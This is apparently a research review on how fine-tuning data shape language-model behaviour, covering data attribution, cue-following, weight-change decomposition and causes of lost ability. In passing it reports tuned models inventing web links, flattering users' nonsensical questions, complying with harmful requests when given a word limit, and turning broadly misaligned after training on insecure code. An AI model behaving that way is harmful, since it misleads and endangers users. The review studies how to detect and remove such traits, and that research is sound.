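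Grouping by prompt revealed narrower changes in behavior. The tuned model added more web links when people asked for help with sensitive problems, and almost all of them were invented. It also became better at naming the benchmark a test question came from, and more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

Goodfire's shorter account, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes a fourth habit that ordinary tests missed. The tuned model began to praise users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics, though its general sycophancy scores hardly changed.

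To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after preference tuning and compared the change in each group of features with the predicted change. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9) when they grouped pairs by response, and 58% (R² = 0.58) when they grouped them by prompt. Many prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

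The 0.9 is high, but the test prompts came from the same dataset, and the same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measurements. The result shows that the model's answers to familiar prompts shifted in the direction predicted from the data. It doesn't show how far a habit spreads to other prompts, or that a particular group of examples caused it.

Removing the suspected examples is a better test of cause. Bhalla and colleagues tried this for the fan fiction by deleting the preference pairs that matched certain search patterns, but preference tuning still made the model somewhat more inclined to write these stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. They suggest that the model had already learned the habit during SFT and that other preference pairs strengthened it, though the search patterns may also have missed some examples.

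### Ranking examples and retraining

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in February 2026, relied on retraining to investigate a fault in Olmo 2 7B. After preference tuning, the model complied with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. For example, it would write false information about a competitor when asked to do so in no more than 50 words. The model refused this request before preference tuning, and both versions refused it without the word limit.

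The researchers represented this change in behaviour as a list of numbers, or vector. They fed the parent its own refusal and the tuned model's harmful answer to the same prompt, and subtracted its average activations on the first from those on the second. Averaging the result over 150 prompts gave a behaviour vector b. Each training pair got a similar vector e, the activations on its preferred response minus those on its rejected response. The researchers then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity:

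similarity = (b · e) / (|b| × |e|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The highest-ranked pair scored 0.59 and the lowest −0.63. The pairs near the top included some whose preferred response complied with a crude or explicit request, and those near the bottom included some whose preferred response refused one.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the dataset, and repeating the preference tuning reduced harmful answers by 63%. Scores on GSM8K and IFEval didn't get worse. The dataset's responses came from twenty language models, and leaving out the four worst sources reduced harmful answers by 84%.

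Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% and slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Goodfire takes this as a sign that many of these pairs were mislabelled. But swapped pairs train the model to refuse, so they would probably reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs hadn't caused the problem.

When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the activation ranking worked better than both a language model that judged how toxic each response was and an adaptation of LESS, which compares the gradients that examples produce. Both alternatives did better for the smallest removals. Once the researchers had built the behaviour vector, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

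### When removing the suspects changes nothing

In 2026, Rosser and Lee applied similar methods to SFT and mostly failed to remove the behaviours they targeted. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, starting from the model after mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and SFT. They then targeted seven behaviours that had become more common, including bold formatting, arguing both sides, liberal-leaning answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

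They ranked the examples for each behaviour in four ways:

- EK-FAC, an influence method, uses gradients to estimate how the behaviour would change if an example had slightly more weight in training.
- The activation method compares how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on an example with how it shifted them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
- A probe is a simple classifier that separates the activations of invented responses with and without the behaviour.
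- A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each example and scores it.

Rosser and Lee removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by each of four methods, retrained the model and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number of random examples. For most behaviours, none of the methods did better than random removal. For example, 50 training examples, about 0.2% of the total, tell someone that their feelings or concerns are valid, but removing 2,500 suspected examples didn't make the model say this less often. Removing the bold markers from every training example didn't reduce the number of answers with bold text either.

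Refusal was the exception, and the probe and the judge worked best for it. The probe also seemed to reduce mentions of ethical theories, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the model it was fine-tuned from on every other behaviour.

To check that the rankings could work at all, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it found most suspicious:

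| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly find a concentrated cause, but this one was much easier to find than the source of a mild habit in a varied dataset, because half of the examples were harmful and the other half were harmless. Partial removal may also achieve little. In the random row, deleting half of the harmful examples left three quarters of the misalignment. If a habit comes from thousands of examples that each contribute slightly, removing a quarter of the dataset might have no visible effect.

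The judge's instructions may have contributed to the failures. They told it to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs, such as deference to the user, so it may have missed some of the 50 examples that contain the actual phrase about feelings. Deleting all 50 with a text search would be a more direct test.

The training run was also small, using a rank-64 LoRA on a 1% sample of the SFT data. The resulting model gave a usable answer in 49% of cases, compared with 98% for the released version. Full training on all the data might teach habits that appeared only weakly in this run.

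### Elicited or taught?

Rosser and Lee's preferred explanation is that the parent model already had most of these behaviours. Its mid-training included instructions, reasoning and data from Tülu 3, so it may have learned an assistant character with all its habits. Almost any chat data could then bring out the whole character, and deleting the examples that display one habit wouldn't remove that habit.

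An experiment that trained a model only on coding problems supports this. The model still argued both sides and leaned liberal. It also used more bold text and made more comments that feelings are valid, though these increases were smaller than with the full data. Refusals didn't increase, but they returned when the researchers added back the examples that the probe and the judge had linked to refusal.

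They also started the parent's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its mid-training data. This alone made the parent show several behaviours as often as the fine-tuned model. Bold text, refusals and comments about feelings remained less common in the parent, so fine-tuning probably taught these to some extent.

The explanation resembles the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that alignment teaches it which format to use. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts part of the intuition but argues that the hypothesis underrates the value of more data.

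Two studies of cue-following show how hard it is to tell whether a behaviour existed before fine-tuning. A cue is a hint towards a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, such as "I think the answer is B." Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. Four of the base models switched to the cued option at most 4% as many times as their tuned versions did. In Olmo 2, the share of correct answers that a cue overturned rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. They concluded that alignment tuning largely shapes the tendency to follow cues.

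Three of them gave a different account in October in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). They point out that most base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so a cue has few correct answers to overturn. When they gave the base and tuned versions of each model plain-text prompts, the base models often followed cues. Tuning made this less common in four of six models and raised it in Olmo 2 only from 33% to 43%. The two studies didn't use identical cues and questions, but the prompt format seems to account for much of the difference found in the earlier study.

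A small amount of unrelated training was enough to make a base model choose the cued option in chat format. Gupta, Zhang and Jin fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. On questions where an aligned model had followed the cue, the fine-tuned models chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time. Even models fine-tuned on 200 coding examples did so 81% to 91% of the time. A model trained on all 939,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples did so 80% of the time.

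Part of the effect appears without fine-tuning. Placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%, so the fault is unlikely to come from particular fine-tuning examples.

They also traced part of the mechanism to a small set of attention heads. In three tuned models, resetting eight heads to the values they take without the cue restored 69% to 92% of the answers the cue had overturned, while resetting random heads restored at most 8%. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into a tuned model barely changed how often the cue changed its answers, so tuning hadn't stored the bias in those weights. These results apply mainly to multiple-choice questions, since the heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

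Training can still strengthen existing behaviour. Moving from preference tuning to reinforcement learning increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 was also less susceptible to them than Tülu 3, which starts from the same base model.

This helps explain why removal worked in some experiments and failed in others. Goodfire succeeded with preference pairs that rewarded complying over refusing, and refusal was also the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could remove. Murray and colleagues' models wrote "I hope it is correct" only if the training data contained the phrase. In all these cases, the models learned something from the data that the parent model rarely did. A developer could check whether the parent model already shows the habit when given a suitable opening or a few chat turns to continue, before searching for the responsible examples.

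### Taking the weight change apart

A bias that no small set of examples caused might still leave a recognisable trace in the weights. For each weight matrix, researchers can subtract the parent's values from the fine-tuned ones to get the change, ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits this matrix into a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each component, v is a pattern in the input, u is what the component adds to the output when that pattern is present, and σ is the component's strength. The components come in order of strength.

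For example, a ΔW with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as large, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two inputs are its patterns, with strengths of 3 and 1. Keeping only the stronger component gives a matrix in which every entry is 1.5. Keeping only the weaker one gives the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Real matrices have up to thousands of components, and one group of researchers has looked for biases in the strongest, another in the weakest.

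### Blocking the largest component

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the bias in the largest component. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes a model with LoRA as usual and saves u₁ and v₁ for each matrix. It then discards that model and fine-tunes the parent again. This time, it removes from each gradient g the part that would rebuild the same component:

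new gradient = g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ

Anything the parent already had along this direction stays in place, so the model can still use it for the task.

The reasoning depends on three assumptions. First, the spurious factor, such as a malicious tone, pushes the weights in the same direction in every example. Second, the task is complex, so its updates spread over many directions. Third, the parent model predicts the spurious factor less well than the task, so the factor produces larger gradients.

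If these hold, the largest component should nearly match the spurious one. The overlap between them, where 1 is a perfect match, is at least

1 − 2T / (S√r)

where T is the size of the task's average gradient, S is the size of the spurious factor's and r is the number of roughly equal directions in the task. This leaves out a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If T is a fifth of S and the task has 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.92. If T equals S and the task has four directions, the formula gives zero and guarantees nothing.

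Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose three datasets for which the assumptions seemed plausible. In two, the task itself was harmful, and the researchers wanted to keep the harm from spreading to other subjects. The third consisted of Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning.

| Training data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
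|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32B model | Misaligned answers on other subjects | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5B model | Misaligned answers on other subjects | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Reddit finance posts, 1.5B model | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. The researchers also tried blocking a direction found using labelled examples of misaligned answers. With this direction blocked, misalignment on the insecure code returned to 3.3% after a second pass through the data, but it stayed at zero with GRASP. This is fairly good evidence that the largest component contained much of the unwanted persona.

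The finance result is more mixed. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice. GRASP therefore prevented a little over half of the political drift but only about a quarter of the fall in quality. Most of that fall must have come from other causes, such as the casual style of Reddit posts, or from parts of the bias that GRASP didn't block.

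The largest component could also be something the developer wants, because it contains whatever was strongest and most consistent across the examples. In the invented customer-service dataset, it might be the company's brief, polite tone. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component and using knowledge of the task to judge whether to remove it.

### Cutting the smallest components

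Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, did the reverse. They fine-tuned every weight of three models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on classification tasks with known shortcuts. They then kept only the largest components of each ΔW, without retraining.

The tasks included MultiNLI, with its word-overlap shortcut, and CivilComments, where online comments that mention certain social groups are more often labelled toxic. The researchers measured shortcut use as the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and those where it fails.

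The gap shrank by 23% to 68% in all 12 combinations of model and task, with an accuracy loss of less than two percentage points. The best settings kept only 5% to 20% of the components. A 68% reduction makes the gap about three times smaller, although the abstract gives the maximum improvement as fivefold.

The method needs no group labels, but the reported figures depend on them. Sun and Troitskii picked the best setting for each case after measuring the gap on test sets with balanced groups, so the reported reductions are probably somewhat larger than a developer without such a test set would get.

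Keeping the smallest components instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping random ones gave results in between, so it matters which components are kept. But deleting most of them also moves the whole model back towards its parent, as restoring weights did in Ye and colleagues' experiment on facts. The parent had a smaller gap to begin with, and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement comes from moving back towards it.

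### Do the two results conflict?

The studies probably concern different kinds of bias. In the insecure-code data, the malicious persona was present in every example while the programming problems varied widely, so the persona was the most consistent thing to learn. In a classification task, every example requires the same kind of decision and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for some of them, so the task is likely to dominate the largest components. A simple task also violates the second assumption of GRASP's theory, so the theory makes no prediction for such tasks.

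The training methods also differed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which limits the number of components from the start. Sun and Troitskii trained LoRA models on CivilComments for comparison, and none matched both the accuracy of full fine-tuning and the small gap of the truncated models. They suggest that LoRA forces the task and the shortcut into the same few components.

One of their experiments fits neither account neatly. They added a marker to every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones, so the marker alone predicted the label. On a test set where the marker was unrelated to the label, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 51% after fine-tuning, against 88% before. When the researchers kept only the largest 5% of components, accuracy returned to 87% and the gap fell from 0.83 to about 0.04. Keeping 20% reduced the gap by only about a quarter.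 The shortcut evidently depended on many components, at least in a fully fine-tuned model, even though such a simple and perfectly consistent marker might be expected to occupy the largest one.

To test this directly, researchers could plant both kinds of bias in one dataset, such as a hostile tone in every response and a word that predicts the right label in 90% of cases. They could train one model with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, then delete the largest component and the smallest ones in turn from each model. If the type of bias explains the results, deleting the largest component should mainly reduce hostility in both models, and deleting the smallest ones should mainly reduce reliance on the word. If the training method explains them, the two models should respond differently to the same deletion.

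## Do dataset biases explain the decline better than forgetting, poor data or large learning rates?

Finding a bias in a model doesn't by itself explain a decline in ability. OpenAI's models, for example, picked up a habit of mentioning goblins without any reported loss of ability. Fu and colleagues proposed dataset biases as the main cause of falling benchmark scores mainly because they had tested poor examples and forgetting and judged that neither was the main cause. Other researchers have since pointed to high learning rates and to training on answers that the model would be unlikely to write itself.

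### What declined

In the main experiment, fine-tuning left the model better than it started. These are the scores, in per cent, of three base models before and after ordinary SFT on TÜLU-V2-mix:

| Benchmark | Llama-2-7b | Mistral-7b | Baichuan-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.6 → 18.5 | 40.0 → 38.5 | 21.2 → 25.6 |
| MMLU | 46.0 → 49.7 | 62.6 → 62.0 | 54.3 → 52.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.4 → 42.8 | 56.1 → 59.6 | 34.8 → 40.5 |
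| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 43.3 → 46.9 | 50.3 → 54.1 | 42.2 → 41.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 31.4 → 32.8 | 32.6 → 31.8 | 30.6 → 28.8 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 39.5 → 40.6 | 40.9 → 42.5 | 38.3 → 39.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.2 → 17.7 | 28.7 → 30.5 | 18.3 → 18.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 20.6 → 21.4 | 39.6 → 39.8 | 24.2 → 23.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 24.9 → 25.8 | 28.3 → 28.2 | 23.0 → 25.7 |

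Llama-2-7b improved on all nine tests, so the decline that Fu and colleagues investigated in this model is a drop from a higher score it reached partway through the data. Mistral-7b and Baichuan-2-7b each finished below their starting scores on four tests.

Some of those drops are tiny. Mistral's drop on TruthfulQA amounts to one question out of 817, and Baichuan's on OpenBookQA to nine out of 500. Baichuan's drop on MMLU is more convincing, at about 300 questions out of 14,000.

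The declines in Llama-2-7b and Baichuan-2-7b may have different causes. Llama-2-7b fell from a peak it had reached during fine-tuning, so it may have lost something that earlier fine-tuning had taught it, such as how to approach a test question. Baichuan-2-7b fell below its base model, so it lost, or stopped using, something it had before fine-tuning.

### Testing poor data and forgetting

Fu and colleagues tested whether poor examples caused the decline by running an automatic quality scorer over TÜLU-V2-mix and keeping only the examples that scored above 2.5. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on different amounts of the remaining data. Its scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard still fell, so general ability can decline even without the poor examples that this scorer catches.

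One scorer with one cut-off can't rule out poor data in general. A well-written answer can contain facts that are new to the model, and Gekhman and colleagues found that training on such facts does harm if it goes on long enough. A scorer that rates one example at a time will also miss a bias that only shows across many examples. Every formal refund exchange in the invented customer-service dataset could get a high score, and the filtered data would still link formality to refunds. The result is therefore compatible with the bias explanation, but it doesn't favour bias over other possible causes that the filter left in place.

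To test whether forgetting explained the decline, the researchers mixed the instruction data one to one with text from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of Llama's pre-training data. The decline remained, although this replay should have helped if the model was losing knowledge because it was no longer trained on ordinary text. At the end of training, the model scored 49.5% on MMLU and 18.3% on GSM8K with replay, against 49.7% and 18.5% without it. Elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training, did worse, with 49.0% and 15.8%.

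These results are evidence against the simplest form of forgetting. But replaying web text mainly gives the model practice at continuing web text. That may not correct the problem if fine-tuning has changed which task the model infers from a prompt, as Kotha and colleagues proposed.

The replayed sample was also small. If it had as many sequences as the instruction data, each at the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, it contained about 330 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the two trillion used to pre-train Llama 2. Most rare facts therefore wouldn't appear in it.

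Replay is also meant to preserve the base model's abilities, but Llama-2-7b's peak score was higher than the base model's. Replaying pre-training text wouldn't necessarily preserve an improvement that came from instruction tuning.

Forgetting is the loss of an ability, and dataset bias is one possible cause of it, so both can apply to the same decline. If a model stops showing its working because most of its training answers were short, it has forgotten how to reason in writing, in the sense that matters for a benchmark, because of a dataset-wide bias.

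### Did anyone change the bias?

An argument by elimination also depends on a complete list of possible causes. Fu and colleagues used a single learning rate for each base model, so they didn't test whether a lower one would have prevented the decline. They also didn't remove or add a known bias. They write that they are "agnostic to the specific form of the bias", so they hadn't identified a specific one to remove.

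Fu and colleagues looked for traces of bias in wrong answers. They split the data at random into four parts and trained a model on each. Of the MMLU questions that at least one model got wrong, all four missed 48.7%, and each model was the only one to miss between 3.3% and 4.8%. They attribute these unique errors to shortcuts specific to each model.

Dataset-wide biases are unlikely to explain the unique errors, because random splitting would put the same biases in each quarter of the data. A shared bias would show up among the shared errors, where it would be hard to distinguish from a simple lack of knowledge. The unique errors could come from memorised details or from chance, since even models trained on identical data in a different order give different answers to some questions. Merging the four models improved their scores, but this doesn't show that the errors came from biases, because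 averaging weights can dilute any change that the models don't share.

The researchers varied the data more when they trained Llama-2-7b separately on each of six datasets. Four of them raised its MMLU score from 46.0% to between 46.7% and 47.2%. Baize, a set of chatbot-written answers on medicine, programming and general questions, lowered it to 45.0%, and Camel, a set of science and mathematics problems, lowered it to 44.7%. Baize and Camel both slightly raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard.

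So the choice of dataset matters, but this comparison can't show why. Baize and Camel were the largest of the six datasets, with about 158,000 and 110,000 examples, so training on them took more steps. Camel's answers were on average about nine times as long as Baize's, so short answers are not the common factor.

Studies that changed a known bias give more direct evidence, though none of them used TÜLU-V2-mix. Ghosh and colleagues reduced invented facts by shortening the training answers. Krishna and colleagues balanced the labels in a set of reviews, which improved performance on one new task and worsened it on another. Murray and colleagues changed Tülu 3's behavior by retraining it on changed data, but they didn't measure general ability in those experiments.

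### How much the learning rate matters

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on MedCalc, the set of medical calculations, at two learning rates. General ability here is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, without HumanEval for Gemma3-4B:

| Model | General ability at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General ability at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc at 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
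|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% | 62% | 55% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 78% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma3-4B | 27% | 67% | 55% | 56% |
| Average | 38% | 69% | 56% | 53% |

With a fifth of the learning rate, the models kept 31 more points of general ability but scored about two points lower on MedCalc. The training data and their biases were the same in both cases, so the size of the decline can't depend on the dataset alone.

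The biases may still have done harm. The data determine which changes reduce the loss, and the learning rate affects how much the model changes at each step. At the lower rate, the models may have learned the same habits with less damage to unrelated abilities, or they may have learned the medical skill but fewer of the habits. Counting how often each model answers an ordinary question in the style of a MedCalc solution could distinguish these possibilities. If models trained at both rates did so equally often, the extra damage at the higher rate would need another explanation.

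Results on Lin and colleagues' other dataset suggest that the effect of the learning rate depends on the data. The models classified shopping results by how well each product matched a search. The lower rate gave the better balance of task performance and general ability when the training answers included written reasoning, but the higher rate did about as well when the answers contained only the label.

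In the researchers' theory, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of hard-to-predict tokens in an average example. If answers with reasoning have 16 such tokens and answers without reasoning have four, the largest safe step is twice as large for the answers without reasoning. But those answers are also shorter and have a simpler format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hard-to-predict tokens.

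It is uncertain how much of this applies to Fu and colleagues' results. A higher learning rate lowered scores less on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, than on tests that require longer answers. Fu and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama-2-7b, 60 times Lin and colleagues' higher rate, but they trained only LoRA adapters, which usually need higher rates. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, LoRA at 5 × 10⁻⁶ scored only 27% on MedCalc, half the score of full fine-tuning. Settling the matter would require repeating the TÜLU-V2-mix experiment at several learning rates.

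A low rate can also prevent a model from learning the new task. When Lin and colleagues trained a coding model on mathematics, 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best and 5 × 10⁻⁷ was too low. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. The lower rate caused less forgetting but didn't reach the same performance on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. That rate was still twice the one that worked best for Lin and colleagues, so what counts as a low rate depends on the model, the task and the training setup.

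Sabbaghi and colleagues found that the learning rate isn't the only factor. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics solutions with ordinary SFT and with InfoSFT, which gives more weight to moderately hard tokens, using the same learning rate and number of steps for both. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy on MATH500 from 33% to 62%, but the share of AMC competition problems that the model could solve within eight attempts fell from 63% to 54%. InfoSFT raised that share to 68%. Its reweighting shrinks many gradients, which may act partly like a lower learning rate, but InfoSFT caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT across a range of rates.

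### Training on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it writes itself, which researchers call on-policy data. SFT usually relies on answers written by people or other models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best trade-off each method could achieve between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. As performance on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them.

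They explain this by how far training moves the model's answers from its parent's. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, on prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability that the parent gives an answer, q is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the parent strongly prefers A. Reinforcement learning rewards both and mainly makes wrong answers rarer. A dataset whose writers always chose B pulls the model towards B:

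| Answer | Parent | After reinforcement learning | After SFT on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| B, correct | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the parent | 0 | 0.14 | 3.51 |

The two fine-tuned models are right equally often, but SFT has moved the model much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution closest to the parent. (For the proof they measure the distance in the opposite direction, with the probabilities swapped.)

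The researchers checked this in a small network trained to recognise pictures of digits and clothes. They fine-tuned it to answer pictures of even digits with any even digit and pictures of odd digits with any odd digit, then measured how well it still recognised clothes. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training runs (R² = 0.96). The size of the weight changes accounted for between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

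This experiment comes close to varying a dataset bias directly, because each picture had several correct labels and the choice among them was an arbitrary convention. Two conventions gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but both fell on the same curve when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence. When they chose the convention closest to the network's existing answers, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Dataset biases may therefore do damage in proportion to how far they move the model from its original behavior. If so, a bias that the original model already had would do little harm, however consistently it appeared in the data.

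Chen and colleagues found an even larger gap between the methods. They trained instruction-tuned models on one task at a time and measured the average loss on the others, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. For SFT, they used correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement:

| Model and new task | Gain from SFT | Loss elsewhere from SFT | Gain from reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere from reinforcement learning |
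|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Part of the loss may be in safety behaviour, which fine-tuning easily disturbs, and not in reasoning or knowledge.

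The other differences between reinforcement learning and SFT seem to matter less. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its parent made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. In both studies, a simpler algorithm that rewarded correct answers without penalising wrong ones also caused little forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues added wrong answers to training on other models' outputs, the model still forgot about as much as with SFT.

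Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on the parent model's own correct answers. The models still forgot a great deal, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation. When the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. One possible reason is that a fixed set of answers lets the model memorise particular wordings, while new answers vary the wording and stay close to what the model would currently write.

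### Objections to the distance explanation

Lin and colleagues suggest that high learning rates may partly explain earlier reports of severe forgetting, including *RL's Razor*. In that paper, Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings and compared the best results for each method, which is a reasonable answer to this concern. Chen and colleagues' answer is weaker because they compared two learning rates, neither as low as those Lin and colleagues used.

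Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data reduce forgetting but report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting "does not always hold" in their experiments. Lin and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT on MedCalc and found almost no benefit at any of three learning rates. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001, which may have been too small to keep the model close to the original model.

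The theory is also less straightforward than the results suggest. As Lambert explains, SFT learns from samples of the target answers, while reinforcement learning learns from answers sampled from the model itself. SFT should therefore spread probability over everything in the target, while reinforcement learning should concentrate it on a few good answers. Of the two, reinforcement learning sounds more likely to erase old abilities.

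Chen and colleagues examined this using one bell-shaped curve to represent old knowledge and another to represent the new task. When trained to the same level on the new task, a model with a single curve lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement-learning objective. A model with two curves lost 0.12 under SFT and almost nothing under reinforcement learning, which could move one curve and leave the other in place. A language model is probably more like the two-curve model, but this is only an analogy.

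Even where the correlation is strong, it doesn't explain how the damage happens. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on a new task disrupts old abilities. Learning a dataset-wide bias could be one way this happens.

### What 1,070 fine-tuned models show

Most of these experiments used only a few datasets and models. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained 1,070 models from 12 base models, most with about 7 billion parameters. They used ten datasets, usually with 1,000 examples from each, and compared scores on 12 benchmarks before and after SFT.

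The best predictor of improvement was the perplexity of the training data under the base model, and datasets with lower perplexity generally led to larger gains. Perplexity is e raised to the average token loss, so an average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Example length and similarity in topic to the benchmark were weaker predictors.

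This fits the idea that training does less damage when the data are close to what the model would write anyway. But the comparison can't isolate that cause, because the ten datasets differ in many ways at once. For example, data converted from older language-processing tasks lowered most scores, but they also have an unusual format. A dataset might be hard for the model to predict because it contains unfamiliar facts, an unfamiliar style or errors, and perplexity can't distinguish these.

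Low perplexity doesn't always prevent forgetting either. A model's own answers have low perplexity because the model generated them, yet Chen and colleagues' models still forgot when they trained on a fixed set of their own answers. The two studies measured different things, though. Harada and colleagues measured average gains in base models, while Chen and colleagues measured losses in models that were already instruction-tuned.

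The results also give little evidence of a simple link between data quality and outcome. Training on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully selected examples, gave no better results than training on Alpaca or UltraChat, two sets of machine-written instructions and conversations. More data did not reliably help or harm either. In three of the base models, training on 20,000 examples gave no consistent advantage over 1,000. Fu and colleagues saw scores peak and then fall, but their dataset had more than 300,000 examples.

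The effect of a dataset also depended on the base model. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and opposite effects on another. This is hard to explain if the harm comes from the data alone, whether through bias or some other property.

In 2026, researchers moved towards asking when SFT generalises rather than whether it does. Ren and colleagues describe their *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* as a conditional analysis of optimisation, data and model capability. Other results from that year show that two of these factors matter. Li and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b solutions shows that data does, and Sabbaghi and colleagues showed the same for capability when they found that discounting improbable tokens held back a model that knew little mathematics.

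### Where the explanations make different predictions

| Explanation | Prediction | Test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Poor examples | Stricter filtering reduces the decline | One filter with one cut-off, and the decline remained |
| Lack of practice on old material | Replay reduces the decline | One mixture with web text, and the decline remained |
| Dataset-wide bias | Removing a shared habit, with the content and learning rate unchanged, reduces the decline | Shorter answers reduced invented facts, but nobody has tried this on the dataset behind the original claim |
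| Memorised answers | New answers in each pass cause less decline than repeated ones | Supported, although the new answers were also closer to the current model |
| High learning rate | A lower rate avoids the decline at nearly the same task performance | Supported on medical calculations, but a lower rate fell short on the new task in another study |
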